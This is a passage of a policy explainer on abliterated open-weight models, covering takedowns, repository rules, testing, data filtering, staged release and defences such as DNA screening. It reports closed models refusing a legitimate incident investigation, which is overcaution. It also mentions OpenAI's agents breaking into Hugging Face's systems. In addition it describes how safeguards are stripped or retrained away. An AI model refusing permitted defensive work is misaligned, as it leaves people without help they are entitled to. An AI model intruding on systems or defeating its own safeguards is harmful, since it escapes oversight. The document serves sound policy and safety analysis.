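The law may not easily reach more than a thousand producers, so redistributors look like a better target. In 10a Labs' census, three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, while the 22 busiest producers made 31% of the originals. Application developers also depend on compressed copies, so 10a Labs considers redistribution the main bottleneck in the supply.

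Deleting the three accounts would have removed 4,205 compressed copies and left 3,959. But the share of copies removed probably overstates the effect on users, because several redistributors often compress the same model, as with the Venice model and its 73 versions. If Hugging Face deletes five of the ten accounts that offer a model, anyone can still download it from the other five. To judge a takedown, an official would need to know how many models lost their last public copy, which 10a Labs does not report.

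One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs doesn't say whether the site or the account's owner removed it. 10a Labs asserts that copies of the account's 936 models persist elsewhere. This is plausible, since the account repackaged models that other people had published, but 10a Labs doesn't report having searched for the copies.

A simple test of whether deleting the account limited access would be to take 100 of the 936 models, look for each in other Hugging Face accounts, in Ollama's library and on ModelScope, and repeat the search three months later. If 90 of the 100 were still easy to download, the deletion achieved little. If only 40 were, action by redistributors would be an effective way to limit access.

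Other people could take over a deleted redistributor's work fairly quickly. Mradermacher, the largest redistributor, partly automates its process. Tensorblock runs an automated conversion service with three people, and a community of about 4,000 members converts models for Apple computers. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A four-bit copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so one such copy for each of mradermacher's 2,905 repositories would total about 12 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. The real collection is probably several times larger because repositories often hold several versions, and a new host would also have to pay for the traffic.

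Deleting a whole account can remove a lot of harmless material. RichardErkhov, a student developer in Cyprus, has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs identified 364 as altered. Deleting the account would remove more than 25,000 others along with those 364. Hugging Face could delete only the 364 repositories, but it would have to judge them one by one. Mradermacher and Triangle104 specialise more in uncensored models, which 10a Labs estimates made up about three-quarters or more of what each published.

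Some copies would also move to other sites. In the best available comparison, Civitai removed at least 50,000 image models of real people, and 404 Media later reported about 5,000 such models on Hugging Face. Even if all 5,000 had come from Civitai, about nine in ten of the deleted models had not reappeared there. People may have moved some to places that are harder to search, but this case suggests that a large takedown can make models harder to find even when determined users keep copies.

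A takedown policy based on labels would make monitoring harder. If Hugging Face deleted every repository with "abliterated" in its name, producers who wanted to stay on the site would choose neutral names. Casual users would have more trouble finding altered models, but so would researchers, who have counted them mainly by searching for such labels.

### Hugging Face's policy and its new owner

Repositories have little legal reason to remove an altered language model. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host that promptly removes illegal content once it knows about it, but an abliterated language model is not in itself illegal. The AI Act doesn't require repositories to remove it either, because the Commission treats the person who develops and uploads a model,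 not the repository, as its provider.

The decision therefore rests mostly with Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that the company moderates continuously and regularly acts on models, datasets and hosted applications that break its content policy. More than 29,000 repositories advertised models as "uncensored" in September 2026, so the word alone evidently isn't sufficient grounds for removal under that policy.

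Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to prohibit models whose safeguards have been removed. Jernite replied that some of the group's recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also argued that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because a model that refuses dangerous requests may refuse useful ones too. This happened to Hugging Face when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Advanced closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

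The Hugging Face example is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence against a ban on altered copies, because CBS News doesn't report that the Chinese models had been abliterated. The official versions of some Chinese models already help with hacking, so Hugging Face might have been able to use them under such a ban. A ban would more directly affect researchers who test altered models, though it could let them keep access through approved accounts.

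Enforcing a ban on labelled models would be affordable. Lin and colleagues assumed that each repository takes at least ten minutes to install. At that minimum, ten machines could install all 29,000 repositories in about three weeks. Testing the answers would take longer, but compressed copies of the same original would not all need full tests. Finding unlabelled models among the millions of others would still cost the most.

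A new owner could change how Hugging Face handles such decisions. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia benefits when people run open models, since many of those people use its chips, and it has joined other companies in warning against broad restrictions. But it also needs US export licences to sell advanced chips in some countries, so US officials have more influence over it than they had over an independent Hugging Face. They could press for stricter moderation without passing a law, and the public might find it hard to tell whether a policy change was voluntary.

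### Identity checks, shared lists and licences

A repository could check the identity of everyone who downloads altered models, a less drastic step than deleting them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can verify users and still qualify for the open-source exemption, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. It may process their personal data only for the model's security and may not profit from it.

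Identity checks would deter some casual misuse and give investigators a name to start from. But an open-source licence lets anyone who passes the check share the model with others, who may never be checked. To prevent this, the repository would have to apply the check to every compressed copy and every new upload of the model. It would also hold identity records on many researchers and hobbyists, with the same privacy risks as long-term download logs.

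Repositories could also share a list of known altered files. Britain already uses a similar list for images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a database of millions of known files of child sexual abuse material. Border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds, but the scan misses anything not already in the database. A list of models would miss more, since recompressing a model defeats it, but it would still stop people from easily moving the same file between participating sites.

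If one organisation decided which models belonged on the list for every major repository, a mistaken entry could remove a lawful model from all of them at once, so the list would need published criteria and a quick appeals process. A government might also be tempted to add models it disliked for other reasons, such as a Chinese model retrained to discuss censored political topics.

Developers can enforce their licences without new law. Meta's use policy for Llama prohibits harmful uses, and Meta could ask Hugging Face to remove a copy that breaks the terms. But a developer would have to find the breach, identify the person responsible and perhaps sue in another country, over a copy that earns it no money. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. Z.ai gave up most of this control over GLM-5.2 when it chose the permissive MIT licence.

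EU rules also give developers of models below the systemic-risk level a reason not to forbid safeguard removal. These developers can claim an exemption from documentation duties if their model is open source, which requires a licence that lets people alter the model freely. A developer that bans abliteration might therefore lose the exemption. Banning the model's use for weapons would probably not affect it, because the licence may include proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses.

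### Duties on inference providers

An inference provider is easier to regulate than a repository because the provider sees the prompts and can refuse to answer them. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required chatbots to identify themselves as automated systems, and companies that don't comply risk fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company such as Venice could comply with that rule and still sell a model that almost never refuses.

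A government could require more of companies that sell access to altered models. It could make them verify business customers, keep logs for a limited time, report clear threats to life, and run a separate filter that blocks detailed help with mass-casualty weapons. Because the filter would run on the company's servers, separately from the model, abliterating the model would not remove it. A filter this narrow would still let a novelist write violent scenes or a security tester study malware.

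Some customers, including people who only want privacy, would move to foreign services or run copies at home. Logs would also expose the many customers who have done nothing wrong. The rules would work best for dangerous models that are too large to run at home.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* lists other ways to address safeguard removal, including product liability for companies that deploy modified models. Under the EU's new product liability directive, an injured person could seek compensation from a company without proving negligence. The claimant would still have to show that the product was defective and that it caused the harm. Causation would be difficult to prove if an attacker had also used a search engine and a chemistry textbook. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would affect a paid service more than a hobbyist.

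The paper also lists logs of training runs and limits on large computing jobs without such logs. These measures could help officials supervise companies that train powerful models, but they would do little about someone who removes a small model's refusals in minutes on their own computer.

### Liability for hosting Chinese models

Some American proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, whether altered or not. US hosts would probably respond by removing the official Qwen models that companies use for customer service, along with the altered copies. Such a rule would also be a poor way to reduce the supply of altered models, because only 38% of the repositories in the 10a Labs census came from Chinese originals, while 57% came from Western ones. Even perfect enforcement would leave more than 7,000 repositories in place.

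If Qwen became hard to obtain in the United States, producers there would probably also switch to other models, perhaps altering more copies of Llama and Gemma. The share of new repositories built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then settled at a little under half. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Qwen's popularity as an open-weight family, not to a preference for Chinese models. A host would also have trouble applying the rule to the 777 repositories whose original model 10a Labs could not identify.

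### Criminal offences for purpose-built tools

Britain has taken a narrower approach to image generators. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer such a tool. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition covers programs, electronic files and services, so the offence can apply to anyone who produces a tool, redistributes it, runs it for others or keeps a copy.

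The offence does not appear to be in force yet. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still marked "prospective" on legislation.gov.uk in late August. Police cannot use the offence until ministers set a date for it to take effect.

The Act gives hosts an incentive to cooperate, because a site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. People who received a tool without asking for it have a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Others have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had. The Act also protects people investigating crime, and ministers can authorise organisations to hold these tools for testing.

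According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. It targets offenders who adapt ordinary image models, for example by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and who may then sell them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material online, discovered a web page that linked to models imitating 128 named victims. The training data or description of such a model usually makes its purpose clear, so a court doesn't have to guess what its maker intended.

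A broader EU rule, which applies from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems made to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban also covers a company that puts a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. A company that hosts an altered image model could therefore break EU law through carelessness, while the British offence requires a tool that someone made or adapted for abuse. The EU ban applies to systems, so it may not cover a model file alone in a repository.

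Such an offence would be harder to write for language models. An abliterated Llama will help someone build a bomb, but it will also help with a crime novel or a medical question that the original refused, and nobody adapted it for any one of these uses. Banning its possession would criminalise thousands of people who have no connection with violence. A chatbot that someone trained on bomb-making manuals and sold to extremists would fit the British approach much better.

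Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it a crime to make or supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking. 10a Labs found nine projects on GitHub dedicated to generating malware with uncensored models, and 257 security tools built on such models. Prosecutors could make a fairly direct case against the makers of the nine malware projects. Many of the 257 security tools could help someone test a company's defences with its permission, so prosecutors would need evidence of what each maker intended.

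## Measures before release and at the point of harm

A law against purpose-built tools can apply to someone who trains a chatbot to help bombers, but it leaves thousands of general-purpose altered models online. Governments have better opportunities to act before release and at the point of harm. Before release, no copies exist, and the developer can still change the model or keep it private. At the point of harm, anyone acting on a model's advice usually has to obtain materials or find a computer with an unpatched security flaw, so defences there work regardless of which model gave the advice.

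### Testing the model an attacker would make

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often the official version refuses dangerous requests. In worst-case testing, a developer instead alters its own model as an attacker might and measures what the altered version can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it.

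"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", a 2025 OpenAI paper, assumes an attacker who has technical experts, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded its gpt-oss model for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. It then trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

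OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model that it had already rated below High. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that was already public.

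The hacking version was trained on 264 contest problems in which players break into deliberately flawed software, but it improved very little. It did not beat o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

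A safety group within OpenAI reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The company then released the model.

OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available is fairly convincing, because the company gave extra training only to its own model and the rival open models could probably have done better than their scores suggest. The results are less reliable as a guide to the worst gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialised training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not train the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out earlier. An attacker with better data or later techniques might get more capability from the same weights.

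The hacking results also cover only one model in 2025. In government tests a year later, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a 32-step simulated attack. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. If one did, a developer following OpenAI's reasoning would have to keep it private or find a safeguard that survives release.

Few developers publish tests like these. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI set the pass mark for its own tests and judged the result itself.

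American export controls can also slow this kind of testing. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that many leading biosecurity experts in American laboratories are foreign citizens. If a model produces controlled information about a pathogen during a test, showing the result to a British colleague in California can count as an export to Britain. Permission can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. The Commerce Department requires no licence to share some information with citizens of most allied countries, but the State Department's stricter rules on military technology have no such exemption for biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow exemption for approved testers, with screened staff and records that the government can audit. OpenAI asked the White House for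 a general authorisation in October 2025.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Worst-case testing measures a danger without reducing it. A developer can reduce the danger by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing material, and how well the safeguard works depends on how difficult that is.

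In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the difficulty by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how much hazardous biology the team had left in that text.

The filter worked in two steps. The team used Llama 3.3 to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. A small text classifier could then identify harmless documents among those flagged. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted all the flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The two-step version used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. Casper and colleagues note that the approach also removed many harmless documents.

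The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the questions were too easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format that presented each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

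To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models given safeguards after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which can accidentally undo other safeguards, did not restore the missing knowledge.

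Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the information with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what it never learned. The researchers argue that the extra help is likely to be small, because a person who can find the paper can read it without a model. That is reasonable when one paragraph contains the answer, but less reassuring when someone needs a model to combine many papers or explain why an experiment failed, which the test did not measure.

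OpenAI had less success with filtering. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. They found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The *Deep Ignorance* filter may have done better because halving a dataset still leaves half of it for the model to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works depends heavily on its details, and that developers seldom publish enough of them for a precise comparison.

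Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well for a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Removing this knowledge would also make the model worse at programming, which many customers pay for.

### What retraining costs

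In October 2026, a team that included UK AISI researchers published a less encouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The team studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

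Filtering reduced the models' performance on viral proteins but barely changed it on other proteins. As the unfiltered models got larger, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much.

The team then retrained the filtered models on the proteins they had missed. This restored almost all of their performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. Between the two largest sizes, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If that pattern continued, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost $5,000 to $8,000, but the team tested no models near that size.

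Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one retraining run for the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and they treat one run as enough to reverse the filter. That may be too pessimistic. *The Open-Weight Problem*, The Counterfactual's explainer for policymakers, reports that the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one after the attack. But even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500. The main obstacles are finding suitable material and knowing how to train a model, and Maiwald and colleagues accept that some attackers can do neither.

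Some filtered models may not need retraining to recover the capability that filtering was meant to remove. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that researchers could still use the values inside the model to predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data.

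Filtering therefore stops people who download a model and use it unchanged, or who only know how to run an automatic tool such as Heretic. It does much less against a skilled group, which could restore the missing knowledge once and upload the result for everyone else.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Other methods are meant to make the finished model harder to alter. In circuit breaking, a developer trains the model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal processing but harmless ones do not. Unlearning, which suppresses dangerous knowledge after training, is easy to reverse.

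O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering and found that each made up for a weakness in the other. Circuit breaking soon failed when they retrained the model, even on harmless text. But it stopped a model from using hazardous information in a passage included in its prompt, which filtering could not do. Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, but none resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage.

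The team also tried to teach a model false biology, hoping that an attacker would have to correct its errors first. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that the false documents made the model more familiar with the style of the subject and so better at guessing.

Maiwald and colleagues describe the newer idea of confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can delete that part before publication and keep the complete model for trusted users on its own servers. An attacker could still train the missing knowledge into the public version, so this approach may share the main weakness of filtering.

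| Safeguard | Evidence on how long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Free tools remove it in minutes |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | Typically fail within several hundred steps of retraining, sometimes after fewer than 100 examples |
| Filtering text | Withstood 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, a run that costs about $50 by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate |
| Filtering viral proteins | Retraining restored nearly all performance for less than $80 |

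### Releasing a model in stages

A developer unsure whether a model is safe to publish can release it in stages. The developer might first give access to selected testers, then let the public use the model on its servers, then share the weights with verified researchers, and only then post them for everyone. Casper and colleagues say this lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans while they still can.

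NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to specialised models for biologists. It recommends that developers match the restrictions on each tool to its risk, and that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their models under such restrictions. This subsidy could matter because a university group may find it much cheaper to post a model's files for download than to run a service for years.

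Staged release protects the public only if the company can still withhold the weights after each stage. Suppose a company offers a model on its servers for three months and learns that it gives practical help with a biological weapon. If the company has already promised to release the weights in the fourth month, the trial has only delayed the danger. The company needs to decide beforehand what result would stop the release, and someone must be able to enforce that decision.

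A trial on the developer's servers also misses part of the risk, because its users can't change the weights. The company would learn how people use the official version but not what an abliterated or retrained copy could do, so it would still need worst-case tests.

Sharing weights is risky even when the group is limited. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. A developer that would refuse to publish a model should therefore hesitate to send it to hundreds of outside researchers. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that restrictions should depend on demonstrated risk and on whether a step can be reversed, so releasing weights may need a stricter threshold than giving access through a server.

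The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes making staged release public policy. Its report *Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks "can be effectively mitigated". More capable models would face stricter conditions, and in dangerous fields some weights might go only to verified users with approved purposes. The report calls for common standards to replace each developer's private judgement, because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

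The standard is hard to meet. A developer can show that its own attacks on a model failed, but not that every later attack will fail. Özcan and colleagues, who also wrote the report, admit that all current technical safeguards have problems. A strict reading of their condition would stop the release of any model with dangerous knowledge, while a loose reading would leave the decision with the developer, as now. The condition would work better with a stated threshold, such as a score on a worst-case test above which developers would not release a model, though specialists would first have to agree on the test.

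### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The remaining measures require nothing from the developer. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of protection societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to resist harm, recover from it or adapt to it.

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which make it from a genetic sequence the customer sends. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order the DNA. They can then refuse the order and alert the authorities. These checks are the same whether the customer took advice from an altered copy of Llama, a closed chatbot or a textbook.

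Screening addresses only attacks that need made-to-order DNA. It does nothing about chemical weapons, explosives or organisms that someone collects from nature.

American rules on screening synthetic DNA orders have relied on conditions attached to research funding. In 2024 the White House's science office published a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, kept the link to federal funding but called for enforcement, because suppliers had only been required to attest to their own compliance. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

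In 2025, no federal law required every supplier to screen. Grant conditions bind only grant recipients, so a private buyer could use a company that did not screen. The rules also had little effect on suppliers abroad. Because screening costs money, companies that skip it have an advantage, and only a duty on all suppliers would remove it.

AI can also weaken screening, because software that looks for known dangerous sequences may not recognise a new design. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* in which researchers from institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain exposed weaknesses of this kind and helped to patch them. Suppliers will need to repeat such tests as design tools improve.

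How dangerous an open release would be depends partly on how well DNA orders are screened. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay on an online forum, predicts that under present conditions, publishing the weights of future models that could help people make biological weapons would lead to many deaths. According to the essay, much better screening could reduce the risk, and far more advanced defences could eventually remove it. If that is right, a model that is too dangerous to publish in a country with weak screening could become acceptable once the gaps are closed.

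### Repairing software faster

The equivalent defence against hacking is to repair flaws before attackers use them. A software company must find the flaw, write a fix and distribute it, and each user must then install it. Until they do, an attacker can exploit the flaw that the fix reveals, as in the Firefox tests of GLM-5.3.

Companies can shorten this period by installing updates automatically and by distributing a fix as soon as its code becomes public. They can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and repair weaknesses may still have an advantage over attackers who rely on open ones. That advantage lasts only while closed models remain more capable. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI depends on the same lead, since it offers operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models.

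Finding more flaws doesn't help an organisation that can't install the fixes. A hospital may have to test an update before putting it on equipment that patients depend on, and some old devices no longer receive updates. In 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to meet set deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to be using. The order did not bind private hospitals or water companies, and it covered a flaw only after someone had exploited it. If AI lets attackers use a flaw within hours of its disclosure, deadlines measured in weeks will be too long.

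Unlike the other defences, a patch protects users who have installed it against every copy of every model that would exploit the flaw, including copies that nobody has found.

### Chemicals and ordinary policing

Governments can control some of the ingredients needed to make a bomb. Since 2021, EU rules have barred members of the public from buying certain ingredients for explosives above set concentrations without a licence. Sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules apply whether an attacker got flawless instructions from an altered model or copied them from an old manual.

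In the United States, by contrast, the main programme for protecting sites that hold dangerous chemicals from theft and sabotage lapsed in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it. Controls on dangerous chemicals also have limits, because many of these chemicals have everyday uses in farming, cleaning or industry. A model could suggest an ingredient that is not on the list of controlled substances, so officials have to review the list as models improve. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing specialist agencies with the institutes that test AI. They give the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers already study how new technologies affect the treaty it enforces.

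Police can act on a plot without knowing that a model was involved. Purchases, threats, trial runs and worried relatives provided leads long before chatbots existed. Britain has treated preparing an act of terrorism as a separate crime since 2006, so officers don't have to wait for an attack.

Policing is weakest against someone who works alone, tells nobody and needs only common materials. If models make such people more competent, police will have fewer mistakes to notice.

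### Developers' cooperation and public investment

The measures differ most in whose help a government needs.

| Measure | Who has to act | Does it help if a foreign developer refuses to cooperate? | Does it help with models already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | The developer, or a government once the weights are public | Only as a warning | Only as a warning |
| Data filtering and tamper resistance | The developer | No | No |
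| Staged release | The developer | No | No |
| DNA screening | DNA suppliers and their regulators | Yes | Yes |
| Faster patching | Software companies and users | Yes | Yes |
| Control of materials | Sellers and regulators | Yes | Yes |
| Policing | Police and the public | Yes | Yes |

Measures before release cost the public little, since the developer does most of the work, but one unwilling developer can undo them. If Meta filtered its training data perfectly and a Chinese company published an equally capable model without filtering, attackers would use the Chinese one. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, argues that the United States and China both have an interest in cooperating on the biological risks of open models. The argument has some force, since an engineered disease could spread to either country. But American officials and Chinese developers are in dispute over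 copying and trade, and the two countries would still have to agree on a testing standard.

MacCarthy wants the American review of advanced models to cover open ones. He would outlaw open models that fail a US safety assessment and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which wouldn't depend on foreign consent. He argues that this would make the weights much harder for criminals to obtain. He is probably right about models that need rented servers. But a model small enough for a laptop could still circulate through file-sharing networks and foreign sites, and the US would be assessing a foreign model after its developer had published the weights.

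*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, the framework at uncensorable.ai, also starts from the problem of Chinese developers. It sets out four classes of action the United States could take if it decided that Chinese open-weight models posed an unacceptable biological risk. All but the fourth would apply only after the government had reached that conclusion, for example through standardised tests of dangerous capabilities. The author hopes safeguards will improve enough to make the conditional measures unnecessary.

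Making restrictions conditional avoids burdening harmless models based on a guess. But the condition needs a test and a threshold, and the US government has published neither for open-weight models. Testing would also come late for Chinese models, the paper's main concern, because American officials can normally test them only after release.

The paper's case for urgency depends on its claim that a lack of expertise has been the main obstacle for would-be bioterrorists. It cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and motivation in 1993 but failed to turn anthrax into a weapon because its members lacked the skill. Novices with language models did no better in the laboratory trial, which is evidence that models had not yet removed that obstacle by mid-2025. If later models do remove it, access to materials will be one of the few barriers left, which strengthens the case for DNA screening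 whatever happens to open models.

Defences at the point of harm take years to build, and governments have to fund them or require industry to provide them. They also depend partly on other countries, since buyers can get around a strict domestic rule by ordering DNA from a supplier abroad. But a government can start on them without any AI developer's cooperation, and they also protect against misuse of closed or stolen models and against people who use no model at all.

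Some harms leave no later point at which to intervene. When someone uses an altered image generator to make sexual images of a child, the image is the harm, and there is no supplier to refuse an order or flaw to repair. In such cases, what developers leave out of the training data matters much more, as do laws against making and sharing the tools.

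## Arguments for and against restricting open models

A government could go further than testing and filtering, and stop developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. This would prevent anyone from downloading and altering those models, including hospitals, researchers and smaller countries that could benefit from them. Most of the companies and writers who joined the American debate in 2026 opposed a general ban. They disagreed more about whether officials should test the most capable models before release and what should happen to a model that fails.

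### What downloadable weights provide

A company that uses a closed model sends its data to the provider's servers, and a court can order the provider to hand that data over. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it over copyright, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. People who run a model on their own machines leave no such record with a provider. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for these users, links local control to privacy in sensitive work and to predictable costs, since users pay for the hardware once. They had to weigh those advantages against the convenience and better performance of hosted models.

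People who have a model's weights can also adapt it to a language or profession that its developer neglected. Governments often do this. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of them to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 started from an existing open-weight model, including four that combined this with training from scratch.

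Independent researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, or what changes when someone alters it. Fafuła could compare abliterated copies of Gemma and Qwen with the originals only because Google and Alibaba had published the originals. Governments also benefit from open weights. CAISI has released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that officials would lose this visibility into Chinese models if the US government cut Americans off from them. The warning applies to bans on using Chinese models, and much less to limits on what American developers publish.

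Scientists who choose open models may care more about price and quality than about openness. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers that relied on a single family of models. In 2026, 61% of the open-weight choices in these papers were Chinese models, and 83% of those were Qwen. The study attributes the growth in open-weight use to the popularity of particular models and cautions against treating open weights as open science.

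Open models are often cheaper because any company with servers can offer them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute also credits Chinese subsidies, so openness doesn't explain the whole price difference. In June 2026 even Microsoft, which has easy access to closed models, was considering using a version of DeepSeek V4 to run one of its Copilot products at lower cost, according to the Atlantic Council.

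A foreign company or government can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed customers abroad that they could lose access to models they don't run themselves. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Politico report that the order "unnerved" executives, who feared it would undercut Washington's efforts to sell American AI overseas. If Beijing had given Z.ai a similar order, a company running GLM-5.2 on its own servers could have kept using it, though it might not have received the next version.

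### Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack

Hugging Face needed several of these advantages at once in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff wanted a model to analyse the attackers' logs, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried closed models through commercial services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked these requests. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

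The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and said it finished in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attackers' data nor the passwords and keys in the logs left its systems. SC Media reported that the company advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

A closed developer could avoid the refusals by approving trusted defenders in advance, but those defenders would still have to send their logs to its servers. The case is therefore good evidence for open weights, although it comes from a company whose business depends on them. It doesn't show that defenders need altered copies, because the model Hugging Face names, "zai-org/GLM-5.2", is Z.ai's official release.

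### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

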